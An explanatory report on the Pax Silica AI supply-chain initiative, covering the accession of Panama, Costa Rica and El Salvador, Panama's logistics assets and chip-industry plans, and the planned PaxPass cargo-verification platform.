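# Panama, Costa Rica and El Salvador in Pax Silica: logistics, infrastructure and digital services

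## What Pax Silica is and the roles it gave the three countries

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind artificial intelligence, which include mines, power stations, chip factories, data centres, and the ships, aircraft and cables that connect them. The US State Department launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025. The name joins the Latin word for peace to silica, the mineral from which manufacturers refine silicon for computer chips. Governments join by signing a short text, the Pax Silica Declaration. The initiative's architect is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. Its aim is to reduce the world's dependence on China, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

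*Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, lists seven governments that signed at the launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel*, lists nine governments behind the December announcement, adding the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. Both figures can be right, because a government could take part in the summit without signing. Jewish Insider dates the Emirati accession to January 2026 and the Dutch one to June.

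Panama, Costa Rica and El Salvador joined around the second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Helberg presented them as friendly states that would supply logistics, infrastructure and digital services. None of them makes advanced chips from raw silicon, and none joined as a supplier of minerals.

### What a signatory commits to

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is only about 500 words long. Its signatories encourage partnership on eight layers of the technology supply chain:

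- software, from single applications to whole platforms
- frontier foundation models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems)
- networks and the other equipment that carries data
- semiconductors and computing power
- advanced manufacturing
- transport and logistics
- the refining and processing of minerals
- energy

The list is explicitly open-ended. It includes transportation logistics, networks and software as layers in their own right, which is how a country with a canal or many call centres fits into a scheme with "silica" in its name.

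The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the State Department had always described Pax Silica as being about AI more than semiconductors. The Declaration's wording supports this, since its opening paragraphs are about AI and semiconductors share one of the eight layers with computing power. Carnegie was disagreeing with a narrower view from when India was weighing what it could gain from the initiative. Much of the Indian press then treated the group as a semiconductor alliance, and some commentators thought its members could restrict the chip supply chain at its chokepoints.

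Most of the signatories' promises are statements of intent. They "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also seek to reduce "excessive dependencies", find reliable suppliers and build trusted information networks, including fibre-optic cables and data centres. They regard coordination as essential against overcapacity and dumping, meaning the sale of subsidised or surplus goods at prices that drive out competitors. Finally, they accept the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "from undue access, influence, or control". Although the text does not mention China, this last commitment is the one most likely to burden a signatory if Chinese companies already run its ports or supply its telephone networks.

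The Declaration is almost certainly not legally binding. A text becomes a treaty when the parties intend it to create legal obligations, and drafters normally signal this with words like "shall" and with clauses on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal and disputes. The Declaration has none of these. Its verbs are "believe", "encourage", "seek", "support" and "intend", and it sets no deadline, provides no money and creates no body to monitor compliance. Digital Policy Alert files it under "export licensing requirement", which could mislead readers because it contains no licensing rule. The text also lacks the sentence that drafters often put into political declarations to disclaim legal effect, so the conclusion that it is not binding rests on its wording and the absence of treaty clauses.

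A government that ignored the Declaration would breach no legal duty, but it could lose standing in Washington and perhaps its place in any projects that follow. For a small economy whose largest trading partner is the United States, those losses may matter more than a court ruling would.

The Pax Silica San Francisco Declaration on supply-chain security is separate from the text the June signatories signed, and came later. The United States and nine partners have signed it, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on 3 December. The ten signatories make up well under half the membership.

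### The Pax Silica Fund

The Declaration includes no funding. On 26 March 2026, the State Department announced a separate Pax Silica Fund to provide foreign assistance for projects under the initiative, and said it would seek $250 million for it from Congress.

The words "would seek" matter because a US department can request money, but only Congress can appropriate it. Even then, a partner country doesn't benefit until the department signs an award with an organisation that will do the work. More than eight months after the announcement, Bureaucracy Times still described the $250 million fund as "proposed" and asked how Washington would finance and monitor its commitments.

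The Fund can draw on an older source of money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, best known for subsidising chip factories in the United States, also created the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund (ITSI). The Act gave the State Department $100 million a year for five years, starting in fiscal year 2023, to spend abroad on secure telecommunications and semiconductor supply chains. In July 2023 the department announced ITSI partnerships with Costa Rica and Panama to explore what part they could play in the chip industry.

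ITSI's schedule makes the request to Congress more urgent than it looks, because the fifth and last instalment is for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Unless Congress adds money, Pax Silica's foreign assistance depends on what remains of a programme that another administration set up for a somewhat different purpose. The sums are also small relative to the industry they are supposed to steer. The whole $250 million would not pay for one large data centre, so the Fund can plausibly finance studies, software, training and pilots, but depends on private investors to build the rest. The Declaration's signatories acknowledge this when they speak of mobilising the "financial power of private industry".

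### The June summit and the three signatures

The second summit opened on Thursday 25 June at the US Institute of Peace, with technology companies, investors and officials attending. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 35 participating countries and regions (*Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"*, 2026). Helberg announced new members and ventures that day. One venture was PaxPass, a planned cargo-verification platform that starts in Panama, for which he announced $50 million. The others included an economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies and the first three-way economic dialogue between the United States, Israel and the United Arab Emirates.

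Press reports disagree on how many members Pax Silica had that evening. Jewish Insider reported nine new parties and a total of 22. The Spanish news agency EFE, in ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026), counted 24. The State Department published its own list a day later, showing ten new countries, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

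The figure of ten new members fits the other reported counts. In early May, Banjo (2026) reported in *US to announce Norway's inclusion in Pax Silica group* that Norway was about to become the 15th country to join. Adding ten gives 25, the figure ITIF gave in August, and Paraguay became the 26th signatory on 23 October. The figure of 22 does not fit, because it would leave only 13 members before the summit.

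The counts of newcomers probably differ because they don't all include the European Commission, El Salvador and Italy. Jewish Insider listed Helberg's nine as the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama. The Commission signed on behalf of the EU (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), so the list contains only eight countries. It omits El Salvador, which certainly joined, and Italy. Helberg suggested on Thursday that Italy would join soon, and Vargas (2026), in *The Chip Enclosure*, wrote on Friday that it had joined that week. Adding both countries makes ten. This is a reconstruction, but it accounts for the department's total, and EFE's 24 would then be the same count with one signature still to come.

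For the three countries themselves, the record pins down the week firmly and the hour less so.

**Panama** sent a delegation led by Julio Moltó, the minister of commerce and industry, and Eduardo Ortega Barría, the national secretary for science, technology and innovation. *Panamá fortalece su estrategia tecnológica en la Cumbre Pax Silica de Washington* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that they went at Helberg's invitation. On Thursday, Panama was still among the countries that "would sign on this week". By about midday on Friday, Washington time, *Panamá se incorpora a Pax Silica para potenciar la inteligencia artificial* (Rodríguez, 2026) reported that it had formally joined by signing. Panama therefore signed on 25 or 26 June, more likely the 26th.

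**Costa Rica** had received Helberg the month before, when he met foreign minister Manuel Tovar, foreign trade minister Indiana Trejos, and science and telecommunications minister Paula Bogantes, according to a US Embassy statement reported by AM Costa Rica. EFE's summit coverage already listed Costa Rica among the new members on Thursday, while Jewish Insider reported that it would sign later in the week. The reports may differ because EFE used a list of expected members and Jewish Insider waited for the signing. Jewish Insider named no individual signatory for Costa Rica or Panama.

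**El Salvador** is a member, although it is absent from Helberg's list in Jewish Insider. EFE named it as a new member that same Thursday. *El Salvador Strengthens Global AI Leadership Through Strategic PaxSilica Alliance* (2026), published by El Salvador in English, did too, and cited Milena Mayorga, the country's ambassador in Washington, on a declaration already signed. According to Dinero, a Salvadoran business outlet, Christopher Landau of the State Department spoke at a ceremony, and the US Embassy in San Salvador welcomed the country as a new member. If the Thursday reports are right about the signature, El Salvador may have signed a day before Panama did.

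### Three roles, along the path of one server

In paraphrase, Helberg described the three countries together as friendly states that would supply logistics, infrastructure and digital services. There is little evidence for assigning one role to each country, with logistics for Panama, infrastructure for Costa Rica and digital services for El Salvador. Only Panama received a specific job on the opening day, and each country has some claim to more than one role. It is more useful to ask what the three terms cover, which is easiest to see by following one machine.

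A server for running AI models is made in several stages. A factory, quite possibly in Taiwan, prints the processors onto a silicon wafer. Another plant cuts up the wafer, packages each processor with its memory, connects it and checks that it works, a stage the industry calls assembly, test and packaging. A manufacturer then mounts the processors, often eight to a machine, on boards with network cards, power supplies and cooling. The finished server can cost several hundred thousand dollars, and it still has to be shipped a long way to its buyer.

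*Logistics* is the business of getting it there. That means flights, sailings, trucks and warehouses, and also insurance, customs clearance and the documents that travel with the goods. The parts may cross several borders before the server even exists. At each handover someone could swap a component, or divert the shipment to a buyer whom US export rules exclude. A country in the logistics business can therefore sell a fast route, or a trustworthy record of what passed along it, or both. PaxPass is an attempt at both, and Jewish Insider reported that Helberg also announced a companion project to serve member countries that send valuable AI goods by way of Panama. (Servers this valuable often go by air. Much of the bulky equipment around them, such as transformers, generators and cooling units, goes by sea.)

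*Infrastructure* means the fixed facilities that servers pass through or plug into. These include the ports, airports and roads used to transport them and the data centres where they run. A single eight-processor server can draw ten kilowatts or more, day and night, and a big data centre holds thousands of them. A country offering to host one therefore needs spare electricity, a way to remove heat, and cables with enough capacity to carry the results to users. Such facilities are expensive to build and slow to pay off, so one can learn little from an infrastructure announcement until somebody has committed the capital.

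*Digital services* are services that people use the server to provide, or that they sell to the companies that run it. The first kind includes answering customers' questions, processing insurance claims and writing software. The second includes maintaining the systems and guarding them against intruders. Most of this work travels over a network, so a country can export it without owning any AI processors. A government that uses AI in its clinics or tax office is a customer of the AI supply chain. It is a supplier only if it or firms on its territory sell something to the other members.

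Dinero reported that Ambassador Mayorga presented El Salvador's accession as recognition of its progress in digitising public services, and claimed regional leadership in health, education, data centres, nuclear energy and financial security related to Bitcoin. Some of those would be services to Salvadorans and others would be infrastructure, if they exist at the scale the ambassador implied. Landau's remarks at the ceremony, about a reliable partner and new opportunities to attract investment, expressed a hope about what El Salvador may receive but did not yet describe what the other members will buy from it.

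Costa Rica's best-known link to the chip industry is assembly, test and packaging, which belongs under "advanced manufacturing" in the Declaration. This exposes a different gap in Helberg's three-part formula, since none of his headings fits that work well. "Infrastructure" could include a packaging plant only if the term were broad enough to cover nearly any building.

The roles of Argentina and Chile were easier to explain. Inversor Latam's *Argentina se suma a Pax Silica* (2026) described Argentina as joining as a supplier of critical minerals and energy, and Silva (2026), in *Argentina, Chile Join US AI-Minerals Bloc Aimed at China*, put minerals at the centre of both accessions. Both countries contribute at the start of the supply chain, with copper for wiring and transformers and lithium for backup batteries. Helberg linked Argentina's accession to values as well as minerals. According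 to Idiart (2026), in *EE.UU. destacó la alianza estratégica con la Argentina*, he stressed a "great convergence of values" between the US and Argentine administrations, language similar to the phrase "friendly states".

These roles give the three countries less bargaining power than a lithium producer has. A buyer who wants lithium has to deal with the government that controls the deposit, whereas a shipper can choose another port and a company can move its support desk to another country within months. Panama is a partial exception because the canal can't be moved, though cargo owners can and do go around it. For the most part, the three countries' roles depend on other people's decisions to route goods, place servers or sign contracts, so taking part in Pax Silica is valuable to them roughly to the extent that it influences those decisions.

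### The AI declaration and the Foundry School

Two other products of the summit were open to a wider group, and either could in principle involve all three countries.

One is the Declaration on AI Opportunity, a text on AI policy that is separate from the Pax Silica Declaration. MLex summarised it as committing signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. It appears to be the same text as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which has three parts in the copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Governments support rules that let companies "test, deploy, and scale" AI systems. They plan to cooperate on research into energy, minerals, skilled workforces and chips, and will explore exporting their AI technology jointly to other countries. They also seek to help venture capital cross borders and to enable investment in data centres. The wording is as soft as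 that of the Pax Silica Declaration, so signing it also indicates a policy direction without creating a duty.

By August, 35 countries had signed the AI text and 25 had signed the Pax Silica Declaration, according to ITIF, so at least ten had endorsed the AI policy without joining the supply-chain group. As members of Pax Silica, Panama, Costa Rica and El Salvador probably signed both, since Washington promoted the two texts at the same event, but their membership does not prove it. The distinction has some practical importance because the State Department drafted a letter specifically to the 35 signatories of the AI text. Reuters revealed the letter on 14 August, according to *Pax Silica vs WAICO* (de La Espriella, 2026) in the Panamanian newspaper La Prensa.

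The other product is the Foundry School, a training scheme the State Department is setting up with Stanford University for entrepreneurs, engineers and manufacturing managers across the member economies. Helberg said the department would sign a memorandum of understanding with Stanford to develop a curriculum, which institutions in member countries could then adopt and teach. As of June, the memorandum was still unsigned and the curriculum had yet to be developed. All three countries appear eligible, and Costa Rica could clearly use the training because its chip plants need technicians. But Jewish Insider's account of the launch mentions no university, budget or student places in any of the three.

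ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which is broadly sympathetic to the initiative, found "few tangible outcomes to date" and named the Foundry School and the Panama pilot as notable ones. It also warned that the approach will suffer if partners see no clear benefits. Only the pilot is in one of the three countries, and it is there in good part because of what Panama already had.

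## What Panama offers: the canal, ports, free zones and data links

Panama occupies the narrowest part of the land bridge between North and South America, and much of its economy consists of moving other countries' goods across it. A canal, a railway and a motorway connect the Pacific to the Caribbean over about 80 kilometres, with container ports at both ends. Logistics makes up 26% of the country's GDP and directly employs about 300,000 people, according to *Tu conexión en el PAÍS de las CONEXIONES*, an investor presentation from ASEP, Panama's public-services regulator.

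### The canal, the ports and the routes beside them

Schuler (2026), in *Panama Canal Traffic and Tonnage Rise Despite El Niño Challenges*, reported that the canal had 13,951 transits in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September, 4.1% more than the year before, despite a shortage of rain. Unaudited revenue rose 16.6% to about $6.6 billion. Tonnage rose 6.5% to 521 million tons on the canal's own scale, which measures ships' capacity, not the weight of their cargo.

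*Canal de Panamá cierra año fiscal 2026 con 12,635 tránsitos de buques* (Lasso, 2026) gives a lower total for the same year, probably because it leaves out small vessels. The monthly count in *El Canal de Panamá arranca el año fiscal 2027 con 1,029 tránsitos* (Lasso, 2026) also excludes them. It lists 1,029 deep-draught transits in October, or about 33 a day. The larger of the canal's two sets of locks took 59.9% of the container ships, the vessels most likely to carry electronics.

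Estimates of the canal's share of world trade vary. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's figure of about 3% of maritime trade, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Can the Panama Canal Handle the Iran Fallout* (2026) puts it at 5%. The two figures may cover different years, or one may be based on weight and the other on value. In TeleSemana's *Queremos que Panamá deje de ser un país que solo consume tecnología* (2026), Juan José Pimento, who is responsible for critical and emerging technologies at Senacyt, Panama's science and technology secretariat, claimed 6.5% to 7.4% of all world trade. That conflicts with both other figures, because all trade is a larger total than maritime trade, so the canal's share of it should be smaller. The Chamber also reports that 40% of US container traffic uses the canal, which is more relevant to an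 American initiative.

Panama's ports handle 9.9 million TEU a year, according to ASEP. A TEU (twenty-foot equivalent unit) is the space taken up by one standard twenty-foot container. The number of individual containers is lower, because ports count a container twice when one ship drops it off and another picks it up. The port figures exclude containers that cross the canal without leaving their ship.

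Panama's ports are busy but not especially quick. *Examining the domestic ecosystem for semiconductors*, part of an OECD review of Panama's prospects in the chip industry, cites a World Bank ranking of 405 container ports by how long ships spend in port. Colón ranks 102nd, Cristóbal 236th and Balboa 314th, all behind Puerto Limón in Costa Rica, at 79th.

The railway and the motorway between Panama City and Colón let containers cross the country without using the canal. The government also plans a 475-kilometre railway from Panamá Pacífico, near the canal's Pacific end, to David in the west, with construction due to begin in 2026. It would bring freight trains close to the border with Costa Rica, which has a chip industry. Panama also handles about 216,000 tonnes of air cargo a year, mostly through Tocumen International Airport outside the capital, and at least 16 cargo airlines serve the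 country.

### Where cargo changes hands

Much of this cargo is bound for somewhere else and is transshipped, meaning it is moved from one vessel or vehicle to another on the way. A large ship from Asia might unload a container at Balboa, on the Pacific. A train then takes it to the Caribbean side, where it waits for a smaller ship to Colombia or Jamaica. If nobody has opened the container, tracing it is fairly simple and requires its number, the condition of its seal and the name of everyone who signed for it.

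Goods become much harder to trace once somebody opens the container. Warehouses combine goods from several suppliers, hold them until a buyer appears, and then split them into small consignments for different countries. Panama markets this service. The Colón Free Zone, at the Caribbean end of the canal, has done this for more than 70 years, and companies there can import, store, repackage, relabel and re-export goods tax-free.

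This is ordinary commerce, but someone diverting restricted AI chips would need much the same things: a new box, a new label, and a buyer whose name was not on the original order. The serial number printed on a machine may survive repackaging, but the shipping documents describe the carton and its new owner, so an inspector farther along the route may have no way to connect them to that serial number. This is a reason to put a control in Colón, but it is not evidence that anyone has diverted AI chips through it.

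Panamá Pacífico is a newer special economic zone on the site of a former US air base. It has more than 300 firms in logistics, aircraft maintenance, manufacturing and technology, and a small airport with a cargo terminal. Customs officers are available there at any hour on request. Panama has 18 other free zones and is developing seven more, so a chain-of-custody record that covered only the ports would not include the movement of goods after they entered a zone by truck.

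Of these assets, the canal offers the fewest opportunities to verify cargo. Ships pass through with their containers stacked and shut, and customs has no routine occasion to look inside. Checks have to happen where goods stop, so transit numbers are a poor guide to how much cargo a verification platform could check. In the World Bank's survey, logistics professionals rate Panama highly for infrastructure and for arranging international shipments, but the OECD identified tracking and tracing as its potential area for improvement.

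### How much AI hardware passes through

The case for starting in Panama depends heavily on this figure, but the trade data don't come close to supplying it. In the OECD's most recent comparison period, 2021 to 2023, Panama imported chips worth $26.8 million and exported $12 million. Since the country makes no chips, the exports are almost certainly re-exports. The imports were worth less than a hundred AI servers at $300,000 each.

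The trade also seems to be shrinking. Chip exports were $20.9 million in 2012 to 2014. Panama's main chip suppliers in 2023 were Colombia, Mexico and the United States. Taiwan, where a large share of advanced AI processors originate, was not a main supplier.

In the wider category of information and communications equipment, Panama imported about $845 million in 2023 and exported about $96 million. The three main suppliers were China, Mexico and the United States. Equipment for sending and receiving data was prominent among both imports and exports, which again suggests re-export. The category includes everything from laptops to network gear, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the trade is AI hardware.

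These statistics also cover only goods declared as imports or exports. Containers that only change ships at Balboa, or stay aboard through the canal, normally don't appear in them. The true flow could therefore be many times larger than the declared trade, but it could also be small, because a flight carrying AI servers from Taiwan to the United States has no reason to stop in Panama. The goods more likely to pass through are servers bound for Latin American buyers, heavy power and cooling equipment shipped by sea to the US Gulf and East coasts, and chips going to or from Costa Rica's packaging plants. The chip traffic certainly exists, since the OECD notes that Panama's transport network already supports chip assembly and testing in the region.

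A useful estimate would separate cargo that crosses the canal from cargo that stops in Panama, and AI hardware from other electronics. The $50 million pilot may be a sound test of a method, but without those figures there is no way to tell how much of the AI supply chain it would protect.

### Cables, data centres, power and water

Panama's second network carries data through submarine cables that land there from both oceans. ASEP counts six telecommunications connections, with two more due in 2026 and another in 2028. Pimento, speaking from memory, told TeleSemana there were six or seven and expected ten or eleven within a few years. Having many cables meet in one country lets traffic pass between them with little delay and provides spare routes when one breaks.

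Companies have built some facilities around these cables. The Panama Digital Gateway project combines a cable landing point with a data centre and an internet exchange, where networks pass traffic directly to each other. BNamericas' *Central America*, an undated survey of the data-centre market, named Panama and Costa Rica as the region's main technology hubs.

Panama's data centres are small. There are 17, and Pimento thought the largest had a capacity of 2.8 or 3 megawatts. If an eight-processor AI server uses ten kilowatts, three megawatts could run at most 300 of them, and fewer after allowing for cooling. That is enough to serve businesses in Central America and the Caribbean, as these centres already do, but it is a tiny fraction of the power a leading AI company uses to train a model.

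Pimento warned against copying countries that had built data centres of hundreds of megawatts and then found too few customers. He preferred mainly private investment matched to demand. Senacyt also wants some "sovereign" computing capacity, meaning machines in Panama that serve Panamanian needs, though Pimento conceded that very few countries could claim real sovereignty when the processors and servers come from abroad.

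Pimento gave Panama's installed capacity as 5.7 gigawatts against a peak demand of 2.3, but not all of the difference is available for expansion. Installed capacity counts every turbine and solar panel at full output, which the weather never allows. Wind and solar contribute most in the dry season, and hydropower in the rainy season. Together the three produced 60% of the country's electricity in 2023, according to the OECD, and natural gas supplied more than 21%.

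The reliability of Panama's electricity is a bigger concern than its price. Businesses pay less than 20 US cents per kilowatt-hour, well below the Costa Rican and Mexican rates. In 2019, however, the average Panamanian firm had 5.2 power cuts lasting 7.8 hours in total, against 0.2 cuts and half an hour in Costa Rica. Those figures are old, but the companies and officials the OECD consulted still called frequent outages an important problem. Panamá Pacífico has three substations and backup supply, so firms there probably fare better than the national average. Their experience may be more relevant to a data-centre investor, though the backup equipment adds cost.

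The canal depends on fresh water from Gatún Lake. The locks use it to raise and lower ships, then release it towards the sea, so every transit reduces the supply. A drought forces a choice between ships, drinking water for Panama City and hydroelectric power. This happened in 2023, during the worst drought in the canal's history. By December the canal authority had cut traffic to 22 ships a day, and traffic did not return to 36 a day until the last quarter of 2024.

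El Niño disrupted the canal again in 2026, but less severely. The authority restricted traffic when rainfall fell below normal, then raised daily bookings to 33, starting on 15 October, as conditions improved. Ships were waiting almost 38 hours at the end of September, according to Lasso. The annual results show that revenue can hold up in a dry year, but the delays matter more to shippers with deadlines. The authority's long-term solution is a new reservoir on the Río Indio, which was still a proposal in October.

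Faster customs clearance can't shorten the queue of ships at the canal. If a drought diverts cargo to other routes, a platform in Panama would also lose some of the shipments it was supposed to verify.

### The plan to enter the chip industry

Panama's government wants to join the chip industry as well as move other countries' technology. This ambition predates Pax Silica and goes back at least to the CHIPS Act partnership of July 2023, which was exploratory and included no commitment to build a plant.

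The first concrete result in Panama was an administrative framework for the chip industry, which OECD's *Understanding the policy and regulatory landscape* traces to Executive Decree No. 7 of 30 April 2024. The decree set up a commission to coordinate policy and a council of seven experts to advise it. It also proposed incentives for investors and required the commerce ministry to create a single office to handle all of a chip company's paperwork. At the time of the review, the education ministry had no seat on the commission, an awkward omission given the OECD's findings on skills.

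The full review, the OECD's *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Panama*, covers incentives, skills, local suppliers and utilities. It starts from the fact that the semiconductor industry does not operate in Panama. In data up to February 2026, the OECD found no greenfield investment (new operations set up by foreign companies) in the sector. Panama registered only one international semiconductor patent application between 2000 and 2024.

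The OECD's *Assessment and recommendations* advises the government to concentrate on one part of the semiconductor industry. Assembly, test and packaging could be a logical entry point, because it needs less capital and fewer highly trained people than making chips. It still needs technicians, and Panama has few. A labour survey in August 2023 found only 208 assemblers in the country. In 2020, 294 students finished upper secondary school with a specialisation in electronics. The share of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics fell from 16.5% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. In the OECD's 2022 tests, only 16% of Panamanian 15-year-olds reached the basic level in mathematics, compared with an average of 69% across OECD members.

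The OECD describes a "chicken and egg" dilemma in which universities struggle to justify chip courses when no local employer wants the graduates, while chip companies hesitate to invest where there are no graduates to hire. It suggests starting with training, because makers of medical devices, drugs and car parts need many of the same skills, so students could find work even if no chip plant arrived. The argument is sensible but weaker in Panama, where manufacturing is only about 5% of the economy. The Technological University of Panama has an agreement with Arizona State University to design a semiconductor programme taught in English.

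Panama also lacks suppliers. A packaging plant needs local companies that can repair tools, machine parts, and provide chemicals and packing materials at short notice. Panama had 918 firms in the more technology-intensive industries in 2022, but over half were in computer programming and consultancy, and only 17 made computers, electronics or optical products. About 74% of the 918 had fewer than ten employees. The OECD recommends early-stage finance, business incubators and support for research to help local suppliers grow. These measures would take years to produce a supplier that a multinational would rely on.

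Panama's government launched national strategies for semiconductors and AI on 30 July 2026. The semiconductor strategy aims to bring Panama into the global supply chain and develop talent, according to La Prensa's *Panamá busca insertarse en la cadena global de semiconductores* (2026). That day García Armuelles (2026), in *Panamá apuesta $100 millones en semiconductores con compañías listas para invertir*, put the plan at $100 million and described companies, mostly American, as interested in getting access to the money. Their interest in government funding does not yet show that they will invest their own money.

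A week later, García Armuelles (2026), in *Multinacionales tecnológicas miran a Panamá tras estrategia de semiconductores e IA*, reported that the organisation CASEM had warned that securing such investment would depend on better electricity infrastructure, water management and, above all, training. The OECD had made largely the same points. Pimento said that Senacyt and its partners aimed to finish a ten-year implementation plan by the end of 2026. Panama still had no chip plant three years after the partnership with Washington, though it had a commission, a university agreement and a strategy.

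### What Panama wanted, and why Washington chose it

The Panamanian government's case for joining Pax Silica was mainly about investment. Panamá América's *Panamá oficializa su adhesión a Pax Silica para impulsar la innovación* (2026) presented joining as a way to attract more foreign capital, innovation and specialised jobs in high-value industries. Crítica's *Panamá se incorpora a Pax Silica para potenciar el desarrollo tecnológico* (2026) named chips, AI and digital infrastructure among the sectors that stood to benefit. Ortega Barría, who heads Senacyt and co-led the delegation to Washington, argued at the launch of the chip strategy that Panama could not stay on the sidelines. His colleague Pimento wanted the country to make technology as well as consume it.

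The investor presentation gives a fair picture of what Panama's commerce ministry, under Julio Moltó, the delegation's other leader, can offer. The slides carry the ministry's web address and promote Panama as a place to gather goods from abroad, do some work on them and distribute them across the Americas. They advertise sea deliveries to Central America in one to three days and to the Atlantic side of North America in four to six, as well as 23 trade agreements and the use of the US dollar as official currency.

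The two sides' aims are in some tension, since Washington's immediate interest is in Panama's existing ports and customs posts, while Panama is hoping largely for new factories and jobs. A successful pilot would make Panama a more trusted transit point for chips, but would do little by itself to bring chip packaging there.

When the State Department opened the call for applications on 12 August, Helberg told Bloomberg that the reasons for starting in Panama were his visit there in May and the country's interest in the programme, PYMNTS reported. Bloomberg itself added that the canal is important to shipping. Neither of Helberg's reasons concerns how much AI hardware passes through the country, but they are decent reasons for choosing a test site, because a foreign government can't install a system in port and customs offices without the authorities' cooperation.

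Panama's geography is another reason for the choice, though Helberg's reported answer did not mention it. Ports on two oceans, a railway, airports and free zones all lie within a short drive of each other and under one national customs service. The pilot's designers could follow a shipment through nearly every kind of handover without negotiating with a second government. Washington also had a political interest in the country because of the dispute over Chinese-linked companies in the canal's ports. On 1 September, La Prensa's *Pax Silica* (2026) described Panama as the project's starting point, but the country did not yet have the platform.

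## How the cargo-verification platform planned for Panama would work

PaxPass, the platform Helberg announced at the June summit, would compare each shipment's paperwork with its contents, record everyone who handled it, and help customs officers clear trusted shipments faster. ANI's *US Unveils PaxPass for AI Goods at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) quotes Helberg's promise of cargo verification, risk assessment by AI and "pre-approved expedited processing for trusted shipments".

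PaxPass is the "credentialing and provenance platform" that the U.S. State Department requests in its funding notice, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), although the notice does not use the name PaxPass. It calls the trade corridor that the platform would create the Silicon Highway. The two can be matched because Helberg used the assistance project's full title just before he named PaxPass, and all the features he promised appear in the notice. The department's August press announcement, quoted by PYMNTS, also repeats a line from his speech about putting "our resources behind our vision". The assistance project, which some coverage of the summit presented as a companion to PaxPass, is the programme for building it.

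That announcement came on 12 August, but the U.S. State Department had listed the notice by 1 July and began answering applicants' questions on 17 July. The department's *Questions and Answers* (2026) settles several points that the notice leaves open. In both documents, the department describes what the platform should do and lets applicants propose how to do it. A proposal doesn't have to cover every objective.

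AFP's report in Malay Mail compared the platform to a digital passport for electronic components. The comparison is useful but limited, because crates look alike and can't be matched to a record by sight, as a traveller can be matched to a passport photograph. Most of the difficulty in this project lies in making sure that each crate still contains the goods listed in its record.

A hypothetical shipment shows where problems can start. A manufacturer in Taiwan sells a pallet of four AI servers, worth $300,000 each, to a distributor in the Colón Free Zone who has a customer in Colombia. The pallet sails to Balboa in a container of mixed electronics, crosses the isthmus by truck, spends nine days in a warehouse and then leaves for Cartagena in a different container.

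### Matching the documents

The platform would start with data that shippers and carriers often have to file anyway. The department names three sources. Importer security filings identify the parties to a sea shipment, including the manufacturer, seller and buyer, and where the container was packed. Air cargo advance screening provides similar information about air freight before it is loaded. The automated manifest system holds carriers' cargo lists. Shippers could also choose to add commercial invoices. The software would match these records against one another, look for anomalies, score the risk and send its findings to customs, tax and port authorities.

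The pallet's manifest might list 700 kilograms of computer equipment, while the invoice lists four servers at $1.2 million in total. Software can check whether the weights agree, whether the price is normal for that model and whether the distributor has ever sold anything similar. It might also find that the Colombian buyer registered as a company six weeks ago.

Any one of these oddities could be innocent, so a scoring system combines them. The simplest kind uses fixed rules that assign points to each oddity, such as a new buyer or a strange route. A statistical model instead uses earlier inspections to identify which combinations tended to end in a seizure. The department leaves the choice to applicants. But a statistical model needs many confirmed cases, and those involving AI chips diverted through Panama are probably scarce. Early versions may have to rely on rules and on what customs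 officers know about other kinds of smuggling.

All three of the named filings are US customs requirements for cargo that is heading to the United States or is aboard a ship or aircraft that stops there. The pallet is going to Colombia, so nobody has to make those filings for it unless it passes through a US port. Without them, the platform would depend on Panamanian declarations and whatever information the shipper volunteers. The department's list ends in "etc.", so it could include local data. But servers for Latin American buyers, which are likely to stop in Panama, have the least US paperwork.

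Matching fails when one person writes all the documents and lies consistently. If the Colombian customer is a front for a buyer whom US export rules exclude, the invoice, manifest and declaration can still agree. Relabelling the goods makes this deception easier. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a smuggling ring whose workers replaced Nvidia's labels on processors with those of an invented company. A platform that checked only documents would have had difficulty detecting that shipment.

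### Checking the goods

In the next stage, which the department calls preclearance, AI models would compare X-ray images and high-resolution photographs with the declaration to check for the wrong goods, the wrong quantity or an unexpected density.

Dense materials absorb more X-rays, so a server's fans, power supplies and the metal blocks that cool its processors form a recognisable pattern in the image. If the declaration lists four servers and the image shows three, or shows floor tiles, the mismatch is easy to catch. Processor generations are much harder to tell apart because the chips sit under similar metal blocks, and export rules often depend on the generation. Photographs help by recording model names and serial numbers, but a photograph of a label is weak evidence of which chip is underneath.

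Panama already has some of the equipment. La Prensa's *Panamá evalúa ampliar red de escáneres en puertos* (2026) counted one scanner at each of the five main container ports and reported that the country was considering more. If the ports' 9.9 million TEU a year were spread evenly, each machine would face more than 5,000 TEU a day, so customs has to choose what to scan. Aduanas' *Memoria 2025*, the customs authority's annual report, lists 14 scanners at places such as the Colón Free Zone, the Costa Rican border and the airports. (The two counts may overlap.)

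Tayra Ivonne Barsallo, as head of customs, told Diálogo Américas, a magazine published by the US military's Southern Command, that the free zone had scanners at its entrance and exit. Customs could therefore scan the servers on the way in and out, and a large change in density would suggest a swap. The pallet would be among different goods each time, which would complicate the comparison.

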